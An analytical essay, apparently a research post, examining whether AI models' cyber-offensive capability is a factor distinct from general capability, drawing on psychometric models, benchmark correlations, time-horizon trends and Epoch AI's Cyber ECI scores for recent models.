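For example, two tests with 20 and 21 dice that share five dice correlate at 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson designed ten tests using 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 each counted towards two to five tests, so no die resembled a general factor.

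Thomson threw all 145 dice 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys. The scores passed Spearman's test for a general factor, which requires a statistic close to 1; theirs was 1.04. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand pupils even to begin to distinguish this arrangement from one with a real general factor. He concluded only that correlations did not settle whether general ability was real.

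In later work, Thomson modeled each test as drawing on a random share of a large stock of small abilities, or "bonds". If two tests draw on shares p₁ and p₂, their expected correlation is √p₁ × √p₂, which has the same form as a product of two loadings. Two tests that each use a random 81% of the bonds are expected to correlate at 0.81, as do the two tests in the example without C. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived the idea in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009), and *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) describes the bonds model and the general-factor model as statistically indistinguishable.

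Tredoux (2025) objects that this makes the bonds model less of a rival than it seems. Every bond can contribute to every test, so each is already a piece of general ability, and the model amounts to "a gaggle of little gs", where g is the usual symbol for the general factor. This is a fair criticism of the random version, and it also counts against any hope that small abilities would be easy to remove one at a time. If a hacking test and another test each use a random 81% of a model's abilities, the other test would not use about 19% of those that the hacking test uses. But three such tests together would leave only about 0.7% unused, so nearly every ability that helped with hacking would also help with something else.

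The overlap between real tests needn't be random, however, and the same reasoning applies to cyber tests taken alone. Consider a puzzle benchmark, an exploit-building benchmark and a cyber range. Suppose the puzzles and the exploits both require know-how about memory errors, the puzzles and the range both require familiarity with network tools, and the exploits and the range both require skill at working out why an attack failed. Each test then follows the formula:

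cyber score = 0.9G + 0.3X + 0.3Y + 0.1e

The test requires two narrow abilities, X and Y, and each is missing from one of the other tests. Every test still correlates with G at 0.9, and every pair still has a partial correlation of 0.47, but now no cyber ability is common to all three tests. A researcher with only these correlations would find one cyber factor in either case.

Psychologists call the two readings of such a factor reflective and formative. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that a reflective factor is a real attribute that causes the test scores, whereas a formative factor is a consequence of them. Researchers need to know something about causes to tell which reading is correct. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) makes this point about correlations in general, but suggests that other features of the data might help, such as whether the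 expected scores lie on a flat surface of few dimensions.

Correlations also depend on choices about what the people in a sample study or what the models are trained to do. Spearman knew of similar figures from Columbia University, where the correlations were smaller and less regular, and he attributed this to university students concentrating on the subjects that suit their plans. AI developers also choose which capabilities to concentrate on. If one of them stopped working on security, a cyber component could appear where there was none before.

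### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers needed it for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Two parts of it apply to cyber tests: convergent validity, which means that scores on tests of the same ability correlate with one another, and discriminant validity, which means that they correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities.

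If two mathematics benchmarks rank models the same way, that is evidence of convergent validity, but if both agree just as closely with a geography quiz, there is no reason to think they measure mathematical ability in particular (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Likewise, for cyber capability to be a distinct factor, cyber tests must agree with one another more than they agree with ordinary coding and agent tests, after adjustment for general capability. This comparison also helps when the general index is imprecise. Any part of G that the index misses would also raise the partial correlations between cyber and coding tests, so it would not easily explain a correlation found only among cyber tests.

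Benchmarks of other abilities often fail this comparison. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by the concept each was meant to measure. Model rankings on reasoning tests agreed with those on knowledge tests about as closely as with those on other reasoning tests.

The researchers also used item response theory to predict individual answers they had held back. For each pair of benchmarks, they based the predictions on either one shared ability or a separate ability for each benchmark, and scored them on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect predictions get 1. Using separate abilities raised the score by 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning tests. It raised the score by 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests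 and the other tested whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, which shows that the method can find separate dimensions when they are pronounced.

Reasoning and knowledge could still be different things despite these results. Desai and colleagues point out that they didn't remove the general dimension, which can hide smaller differences. In the example with C, two cyber tests correlate at 0.90, and a cyber test correlates at 0.81 with an equally good non-cyber test. With real data from 53 models, many from the same families, a researcher could easily overlook a gap that small.

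They also found that a shared format, such as multiple choice or free text with an AI judge, predicted how closely two benchmarks agreed better than a shared subject did. When the researchers distinguished three formats, the coefficients were 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared subject. When they distinguished only between AI judges and everything else, the figures were 0.526 and −0.058. Most of the demanding cyber tests share a format in which the model works in a terminal and a program checks the result. Models that are good at working this way could score higher than predicted on all of these tests without being unusually good at security, and that pattern could be mistaken for a cyber component.

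Psychologists separate ability from format by measuring several abilities in several formats. For cyber skill, that would mean giving the same models a security quiz, a programming quiz, hacking tasks in a terminal and ordinary programming tasks in a terminal. If cyber ability is distinct, models that score higher on the security quiz than their general capability predicts should also do so on the hacking tasks. If the quiz format explains the higher scores, they should do so on the programming quiz instead.

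### Separating a model's size from its capability

Kearns's Oxford thesis is about model size, another quantity that can be mistaken for an ability. Its main target is Ilić and Gignac's finding, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), that one general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in language models' test scores, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples. Kearns argues that this kind of factor is mostly a proxy for size, since larger models do better at nearly everything.

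The thesis uses the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice tasks, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve for each task to predict a model's score from the logarithm of its number of parameters, and correlated the residuals. The average fell to 0.48, so most of the agreement was not due to size. Krakauer got a similar result by adjusting for release date, which reduced an average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71.

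An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks produced one dominant factor, with 72% of the shared variance. Kearns compared it with a "structured capabilities model", in which a language model's size influences several capabilities, the capabilities determine the scores through an S-shaped curve, and each task has its own error. This model produced three factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The largest mainly reflected simple counting and parsing, the second mainly reflected reasoning and semantic intuition, and the smallest mainly reflected keeping track of things over many steps. Kearns concluded that the single general factor was an illusion.

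The thesis's comparisons don't support such a strong conclusion. A version of the model with the S-shaped curve but without size produced almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The change in the curve's shape therefore broke up the general factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. The structured model predicted scores on left-out tasks with a lower average error than the method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The 4,395 models also include many near-copies. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 entries from an earlier version of the same leaderboard to 591 for that reason.

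Fitting a straight line to cyber test scores can make cyber capability look like a distinct factor even if general capability explains everything. On a very hard test, weak and middling models all score near zero and only the best ones score higher, so a straight line fitted to these scores will be too low for the best models. If scores on two hard cyber tests both follow this pattern, the same models will beat their predictions on both, and the residuals will correlate. Researchers can avoid this by fitting a curve, as item response theory does, and by leaving out tests on which most models score close to 0% or 100%.

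Researchers can test the statistical claim only by adjusting for general capability itself, not just model size. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in general capability if one had better training data. Because of those differences, cyber tests would still correlate after an adjustment for size alone, just as Kearns's 19 tasks did.

### The results that each claim predicts

Each claim leads to different expectations, and each has rival explanations that researchers would have to rule out.

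| Claim | Expected result if true | Expected result if false | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Given general capability, cyber tests correlate with one another, and more strongly than with coding and agent tests | These correlations are near zero, or no stronger than those with coding and agent tests | Shared format, refusals, hard tests fitted with a straight line |
| Predictive | Models miss their predicted cyber scores by more than repeat runs differ, and in the same direction each time | Residuals are about as large as the differences between repeat runs | Agent software, unequal limits on computing power |
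| Causal | Models that differ in one training choice differ in cyber skill and match elsewhere | Cyber and general scores change together, or neither changes | Refusals that hide a skill without removing it |

A positive result for the statistical claim would make the causal claim more plausible by showing that existing models differ in something that affects cyber scores in particular. It wouldn't identify which training choice was responsible. A negative result would be limited evidence against the causal claim, since existing models could have been trained on similar amounts of security material.

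Testing the causal claim takes fewer models, because the developer controls how they differ. Two training runs that differ only in their security material could show its effect, provided that further runs show how much scores vary by chance. If cyber skill is one ability, filtering that weakens it should lower scores on every kind of cyber test. If it is a set of overlapping abilities, the effect should vary more from test to test. In the example with three narrow abilities, removing material on memory errors would lower scores on the puzzles and the exploit-building tasks but not on the cyber range.

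## How well general scores predict cyber scores

In the two 2025 studies that tested the same models on both kinds of benchmark, general scores predicted cyber scores fairly well. Tests of ordinary agent work, such as fixing software or looking things up with tools, were the best predictors, ahead of measures of all-round ability. Other researchers have compared how fast hacking and software skills are improving, but this is weaker evidence because almost every AI skill has improved over the same years.

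### Forecasting Cybench

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict how future models will do on three agent tests: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. It first compares four possible predictors: a model's release date, its training compute, the first principal component of its benchmark scores, and its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people see two models' answers to the same question and choose the better one. A model's Elo rating rises when people choose its answer, and it rises more when the other model is highly rated.

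They back-tested these predictors by forecasting results they already had. They sorted 38 open models by release date into four groups, fitted an S-shaped curve to the earlier groups, and used it to predict the next group's scores on six standard benchmarks. They excluded each benchmark from the principal component used to predict it.

| Predictor | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 6.8 |
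| Elo rating | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, an average that gives large misses extra weight. General capability was a much better predictor than release date, so shared improvement over time doesn't fully explain the link between benchmark scores.

These errors apply when the new model's capability is already known. A real forecast has to predict that as well, so Pimpale and colleagues used two steps:

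capability = c × release date + d

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × capability + f)))

The straight line was fitted only to models that were the best of their time, and the curve to all models. For leading models, the typical error was 8.2 points using the principal component to measure capability and 9.5 using Elo, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release date. But none of the six benchmarks tested hacking, and some forecasts reached only two months ahead.

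For the agent tests, Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo because nearly every leading model had a rating. They tested models in one simple agent program, with per-task limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens (word fragments that models read and write). They made a second set of forecasts that also used the best published results, many of which came from more elaborate agent software.

| Forecast | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench |
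|---|---|---|
| January 2026, simple agent | 54% | 55% |
| January 2026, best agent software | 87% | 66% |
| Date of reaching 90%, simple agent | January 2028 | June 2027 |
| Date of reaching 90%, best agent software | March 2026 | December 2026 |

The Cybench forecasts were probably too low. The 95% confidence interval for reaching 90% with the best software ran from April 2026 to April 2029, but David Slater of Armadin considered public cyber benchmarks saturated by the end of 2025. He gave no scores, so how far off the forecasts were is uncertain.

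A miss of this kind doesn't show that general capability predicts hacking poorly, because either step of the forecast could have failed. Elo ratings may have risen faster than expected, or models may have become better at hacking than their ratings implied. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they had almost no data on models that reason at length before answering. The Cybench curve also had to extend far beyond the data, since no model in their own runs had solved more than 8 of the 40 puzzles.

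A more direct test is to compare the scores behind the forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues list SWE-bench Verified and Cybench scores for 16 models, all run in the same agent software, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.89. A straight-line fit predicts that a model's Cybench score will be slightly over half its SWE-bench score, with a typical error of 2.8 percentage points. That is about one puzzle, which is worth 2.5 points, and a model could easily solve one more or one fewer on a second run. This leaves almost no cyber residual to explain, but most models solved fewer than five puzzles, so the test could hardly have revealed a small residual.

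Elo predicted Cybench scores less well than SWE-bench did. Across the 13 of 16 models with Elo ratings, the correlation with Cybench was 0.68 for Elo and 0.89 for SWE-bench. After adjustment for Elo, the partial correlation between SWE-bench and Cybench was 0.80. Someone using only Elo would have found that Cybench scores depended on something beyond general capability, but most of what Elo missed also helped models repair ordinary software.

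### General scores and simulated attacks

Cybench puzzles are small, so general skills might predict success on them better than success in a realistic attack. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers both. The lab tested 18 models, three of them with extended reasoning both on and off, for a total of 21 configurations. It ran each configuration on 11 general benchmarks, four quizzes on security and running computer systems, Cybench, and a new test of autonomous attacks.

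The attack test had 15 scenarios. Nine involved a single known flaw, three required the model to find vulnerable machines among several, one required a chain of attacks, and two placed a firewall in the way. Models had up to five attempts at each scenario, and the lab combined the results into a weighted score from 0 to 100.

The lab plotted these results against an overall capability score. On Cybench, more capable models solved more puzzles, and models with a capability score below 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1) solved almost none. The relationship was weaker on the attack test, where several of the most capable models were not the best attackers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 41.7, ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini with 38.3, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 13.3 despite very high general scores. The lab concluded that attack performance "does not stem directly from a model's general capabilities" but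 from specialised skills and strategic reasoning.

The plot only weakly supports that conclusion. Eleven of the 21 configurations scored zero on the attack test, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. The top two models differed by about the average value of one single-flaw scenario. The capability score also wasn't purely general, because the lab's formula gives half the weight to the four security and operations quizzes.

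Shanghai AI Lab doesn't report correlations, but its tables contain every score needed to calculate them. The averages below weight each test equally, with scores rescaled so that the worst configuration gets 0 and the best gets 1. The errors come from fitting a straight line and are in points on each cyber test's 100-point scale.

| Predictor | Correlation with Cybench (error) | Correlation with attack score (error) |
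|---|---|---|
| GAIA, a test of everyday research tasks with tools | 0.89 (4.1) | 0.89 (7.1) |
| Average of the 11 general benchmarks | 0.83 (5.0) | 0.65 (12.0) |
| Average of the four quizzes | 0.71 (6.4) | 0.54 (13.2) |
| LiveCodeBench, a test of contest programming | 0.69 (6.5) | 0.49 (13.8) |

The average of the general benchmarks predicts attack scores less well than it predicts Cybench scores, as the lab's plot suggests. But GAIA, which doesn't test hacking, predicts both equally well. Its 165 questions require the model to browse the web, read files, run code and combine the results. Skill at acting over many steps therefore seems to account for most of what the lab attributed to specialised attack skills. GAIA is only one of 11 benchmarks, though, and choosing it after seeing the scores makes it look like a somewhat better predictor than it is.

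Whether these data appear to contain a distinct cyber ability also depends on the choice of predictor. Cybench and the attack test correlate with each other at 0.84. Adjusting for the general average leaves a partial correlation of 0.72, which would normally be good evidence that they share something beyond general capability. Adjusting for GAIA instead leaves only 0.23, and with 21 configurations the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. That range includes both zero and the 0.47 that a modest cyber ability would produce.

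The security quizzes were poorer predictors than the general average, even though they were the only tests of security knowledge. This is partly because most models had similar quiz scores, which leaves little variation to predict from. Comparing one model with extended reasoning off and on avoids that problem and keeps its training and stored knowledge the same. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 5% of Cybench with reasoning off and 17.5% with it on, while its score on SecEval, one of the quizzes, rose only from 73.6% to 74.7%. Its GAIA score fell from 33.9% to 26.1%, however, so GAIA doesn't capture everything that makes a model better at hacking puzzles.

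### Rates of progress in hacking and software work

Time horizons allow a comparison over a longer period and with newer models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, at which the model has an estimated 50% chance of success. Researchers estimate it by fitting the same kind of S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. If horizons grow exponentially, their doubling time describes the rate of progress.

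Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied this method to five cyber benchmarks whose tasks take humans from half a second to 25 hours. Peters found that the horizon had doubled about every five months and that the best models of mid-2025 had reached six minutes. By contrast, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes on mainly software tasks.

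For many of the puzzles, the human time was that of the fastest team in a competition, and Peters accepts that this could explain a large part of the gap. A team of experts racing for a prize may need ten minutes for something that would take METR's contractors two hours, so the gap doesn't mean that models were over twenty times worse at hacking. If every human time is too short by the same factor, the horizon shrinks by that factor but the doubling time stays the same. Doubling times are therefore easier to compare across fields than horizons.

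*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) shows the same contrast in a reanalysis of METR's software data that allows for errors in the human times and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

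Lyptus Research estimated cyber time horizons using a larger set of 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, horizons grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. They doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months from 2024 on.

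AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a stricter threshold of 80% success. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was down to 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. AISI then used METR's data to calculate a software doubling time of 4.2 months over about the same period, also at 80% success.

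| Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber (Lyptus Research) | From 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Cyber (AISI) | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Software (METR's data, calculated by AISI) | From late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| Largely software (METR) | November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, which looks much faster than the Lyptus figure but includes models released after Lyptus's data ended. The AISI pair is the fairest comparison because the period and threshold match, and its two figures, 4.7 and 4.2 months, differ too little to mean much. Even that pair doesn't cleanly separate hacking from other skills, since METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks.

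Two models released after February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than AISI's trend predicted, but AISI could no longer measure their horizons accurately. Its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same with the sixth after AISI removed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

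Token limits can affect a model's measured cyber capability as much as the choice of model. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the limit increased from two million tokens to ten million. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the study's recent rate. If one team raises its limits as models improve and another keeps them fixed, they will measure different doubling times even if the underlying skills grow equally fast.

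Some doublings of a time horizon also take a larger gain in skill than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the difficulty of 228 METR tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Tasks that took humans two minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that took 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Cyber horizons were still in the range of minutes when software horizons had reached hours. If difficulty also rises little with length among short cyber tasks, cyber horizons could have doubled quickly for a while without an equally large gain in skill.

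### Why two rising trends correlate

Two skills can have the same doubling time without being otherwise related. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and reports similar exponential trends there, though at different levels. These similarities don't show that learning to drive helps a model learn to hack. Developers had more computing power and better methods each year and applied both to many problems at once, which could produce similar trends in unrelated skills.

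A shared time trend also raises the correlation between individual models' scores, and a made-up example shows by how much. Suppose that scores on a hacking test and on a geography quiz each rise by one point a month for unrelated reasons. Individual models vary around each trend with a standard deviation of four points, and a model that is ahead of its time on one test is no more likely to be ahead on the other. If the models' release dates are spread evenly over T months, the expected correlation is:

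correlation = (T²/12) / (T²/12 + 16)

T²/12 is the variance that comes from the release dates, and 16 is the variance around the trend.

| Period covered | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 48 months | 0.92 |
| 24 months | 0.75 |
| 12 months | 0.43 |
| 6 months | 0.16 |

A general test and a cyber test would seem to measure nearly the same thing across four years of models, but their scores would be almost unrelated across six months of models. Comparing models released close together is therefore a stricter test of whether hacking depends on general capability. If it does, the models with stronger general capability should still be better at hacking than others released around the same time.

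In the data from Pimpale and colleagues, general and cyber scores remain closely correlated among models released around the same time. Eleven of their 16 models came out between 20 June and 22 October 2024, and among these the correlation between SWE-bench and Cybench is 0.93, slightly higher than in the full set. Four months of shared progress can't explain a correlation that high. The models in Shanghai AI Lab's tables were also released within a single year, and GAIA still correlated at 0.89 with both cyber tests.

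Both sets of models range from small open ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters to the best commercial models of the time. This wide spread in capability makes high correlations easier to get than they would be among leading models alone. The test also can't rule out shared causes other than time, such as differences in developers' resources.

Neither study regresses cyber scores on coding and reasoning scores together, which would show how much each contributes. The estimates would be very uncertain, because one study has only 16 models and the other 21 configurations, and the general scores correlate strongly with one another.

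Later results from AISI could supply some of the missing evidence, because they include models released at about the same time that differ in hacking skill. In July 2026, AISI reported scores on 70 of its cyber tasks for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. At AISI's estimated rate of progress, a lag of four or five months means an open model has about half the time horizon of the best closed model released alongside it. General capability explains this gap if open models are equally far behind on ordinary agent tests, but if they are closer to the best closed models on those tests than on hacking, they have a cyber residual.

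## Models that hack better or worse than their general scores predict

Epoch AI puts general capability and cyber skill on similar scales, so the difference between a model's two scores roughly measures how much better or worse it hacks than its general score predicts. For the leading models of 2026 with both scores published, the differences are about three points or less, while the best general scores rise by about 14 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was probably further ahead of the trend in hacking than in general capability, although Epoch's data include no general score for it. Open-weight models seem to lag further behind on hacking than on other tests, but much of the extra lag comes from comparing different dates. Refusals, cheating and other measurement errors can shift a cyber score by more than any of these differences.

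### How Epoch AI builds the Cyber ECI

To measure capability in a narrower field such as mathematics, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in that field. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

Estimating hacking capability took an extra step because the general index has almost no cyber tests, so it couldn't supply their difficulties and slopes. Epoch first refitted the index with 34 cyber benchmarks added. Because some models had taken both cyber and ordinary tests, Epoch could put hacking puzzles and mathematics problems on one scale. It then held the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimated each model's capability from its cyber scores. The general scores it shows alongside come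 from the ordinary index, so the added tests don't affect them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the 15 test suites in an early version of the Cyber ECI. They include CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Irregular's CyScenarioBench, four levels of AISI puzzles, two AISI ranges and 15 private OpenAI ranges. If we count each level and range separately, and count OpenAI's puzzle suite twice because OpenAI has run it in two setups, the total is 34. This matches the current version's count, so the two versions may use the same collection. Most of the suites test exploit building, but Microsoft's CTI-REALM tests whether models can write rules that detect attacks, and NL2Bash tests whether they can turn English instructions into computer commands. The Cyber ECI therefore measures something slightly broader than offensive capability.

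Because of the joint refit, the Cyber ECI can't show whether hacking has improved faster than general capability over the long run. Suppose hacking skill had grown twice as fast as general capability in every model. Cyber scores would climb from low to high over half as many points on the general index, so the refit would give the cyber tests slopes twice as steep. When Epoch used those slopes to convert cyber scores back into capability, they would cancel out the faster growth, and the Cyber ECI would rise at the same pace as the general index.

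A jump by a single model doesn't cancel out in this way, because each benchmark has the same slope for every model. The Cyber ECI can therefore show one model pulling ahead, or the cyber scores of one developer's models rising from below their general scores to above them.

Epoch's description suggests that it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the Cyber ECI, as it does on the general index. If so, both models have a cyber residual of zero by definition, and any peculiarity in either one affects every other model's score. Suppose GPT-5 is slightly weak at hacking and belongs at 148. Fixing it at 150 would stretch the 18 points between the two models to 20, and a model that belongs at 160 would appear at 163. This stretching could give all recent models a small positive residual, so differences between models' residuals are more informative than the residuals themselves.

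### Whether Mythos Preview was ahead only at hacking

In June 2026, Epoch used the Cyber ECI to check Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability. It fitted a straight line to progress in cyber scores since early 2025 and measured how many months ahead of the line each new model was. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

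The seven-month figure is for the version Anthropic gave to partner companies in April. An earlier version, which some testers used, was very close to GPT-5.5. Much of the April version's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 programs on the Ethereum blockchain that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations that used it, reports of serious flaws rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a widely used program whose maintainers had already checked it with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier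 models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them at this task by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in mathematics and programming as well as hacking, its hacking was only as good as its general capability would predict, and its cyber residual was zero. Epoch AI's data for the general index had no score for Mythos Preview as of 1 September 2026. The closest substitute is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, the same day as Mythos 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests.

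Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the general index, half a point above the trend for its release date. If Mythos Preview was equally capable in April, it was about three points above that month's trend. The trend rises 1.2 points a month, so general capability would account for two and a half months of Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in hacking, and the other four or five months would be specific to hacking. For general capability to explain the whole lead, Mythos Preview would have needed a general score of about 168, well above what Fable 5 scored two months later.

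That makes it likely that Mythos Preview hacks better than its general capability predicts, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. At the low end of Epoch's interval, Mythos Preview was only three months ahead on hacking, and a general lead of two and a half months would explain nearly all of that. Mythos Preview may also have been stronger or weaker than Fable 5 in general capability.

GPT-5.5 received less attention, but its residual may be just as large. Its general score of 158.7 was 1.5 points below the trend for April, which put it a little over a month behind. It was three months ahead of the trend on hacking, so it hacked about four months ahead of what its general score would predict. These comparisons are rough because Epoch's general trend uses only models that set a record on release, starts in September 2024 and may treat models differently from the cyber trend.

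### Comparing the two indices directly

Subtracting the general score from the cyber score compares the two without using the trend lines. The cyber scores below come from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives them as whole numbers. The general scores are from 1 September for the first two models and from 23 October for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

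| Model | General ECI | Cyber ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 157 | about +0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 162 | about +3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 171 | about +2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 171 | about +2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | not in the data | 165 | unknown |
| GLM-5.3 | not in the data | 160 | unknown |

The difference between GPT-5.5's cyber and general scores stands out, but both scores are uncertain. The 90% interval for its general score runs from 156.4 to 161.5. Mantell and Stewart warn that some Cyber ECI scores come from only a few tests. Epoch requires at least two tests in a field before scoring a model in it.

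The general index also changes as Epoch adds data. Between 16 September and 23 October, GPT-6 Astra's general score rose from 166 to 169 and Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 164 to 166. If other models' leads over GPT-5 had grown in the same proportion, GPT-5.5's general score would have reached about 160, and the gap between its hacking and general scores would have fallen to about two points. GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 would then all score about two points higher on hacking than on the general index, which could reflect how Epoch sets the scale. GPT-5.4 would score slightly lower on hacking than on the general index, but the difference would be too small to mean much.

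Differences of this size also occur in subjects other than hacking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares GPT-6 Astra with Fable 5.1 using the September scores. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score was four points above its general score, and its software engineering score was two points below. Fable 5.1's software engineering score was three points above its general score. As a result, GPT-6 Astra was three points behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering, although its general score was two points higher.

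OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, have the same general score and the same cyber score, so they don't show a similar contrast on hacking. Two models are too few to rule out a distinct cyber ability, but this pair provides no evidence of one. If cyber scores usually differ by only two or three points from what general scores predict, hacking is no more separate from general capability than mathematics or software engineering is.

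### Whether open-weight models lag further behind on hacking

Open-weight models could fall further from their predicted hacking scores, since many come from developers with less computing power and different priorities. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the general index since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published on 16 October, reports a longer lag for hacking. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

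At face value, these figures suggest that open models are two or three months further behind on hacking than in general. But the general figure is an average over about five months, while the cyber figure describes one model, GLM-5.3, in October. That model had been announced by mid-August, when Z.ai was giving access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Its Cyber ECI of 160 lies between those of GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April, so the lag is four or five months if counted from August instead of October.

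The general lag also depends on how one measures it. Epoch put the average gap at four months and at eight points, but eight points takes nearly seven months at a rate of 14 points a year. Some individual models also lagged by more than four months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.0 in April 2026, five months after a closed model first passed that score. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, scored 152.0 in June, seven months after a closed model first reached that score.

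Z.ai's models were behind by about the same number of points on both indices. GLM-5.2 was 10.5 points below the best closed model on the general index when it came out in June, and GLM-5.3 was 11 points below the best on the Cyber ECI in October. This compares two different models, but it gives no reason to think Z.ai's models are unusually weak at hacking.

Other estimates of the cyber lag, from early 2026, were made closer to the date of the general estimate. In one, reported by The Decoder, Lyptus Research found open models 5.7 months behind on its cyber tasks. That is somewhat longer than Epoch's four-month general lag, but Lyptus used different tests and measured progress differently.

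Open models can also be far behind in fields that have nothing to do with security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture, on which open models were about seven months behind in September. The general lag also grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. If it kept growing, the general and cyber lags may have been closer together by October than in the published figures.

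By contrast, GLM-5.2 appears to hack slightly better than its general scores predict. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in several fields and found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On cyber tests, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind the model it matched overall, but about four months behind the one it matched on hacking.

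CAISI's result is useful because one organisation ran both sets of tests at the same time, though only on one open model. AISI found that, on its cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier, which is consistent with the shorter cyber lag. These comparisons don't show that open-weight models as a group are worse at hacking than their general scores predict.

### Refusals

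Refusals can make a model look worse at hacking than it is. Many developers train their models to refuse requests that could help an attacker, or add software that blocks such requests. A tester who uses the public version measures both the model's skill and how often it refuses. AISI avoided this in its Zero Energy tests by switching off the models' cyber safeguards.

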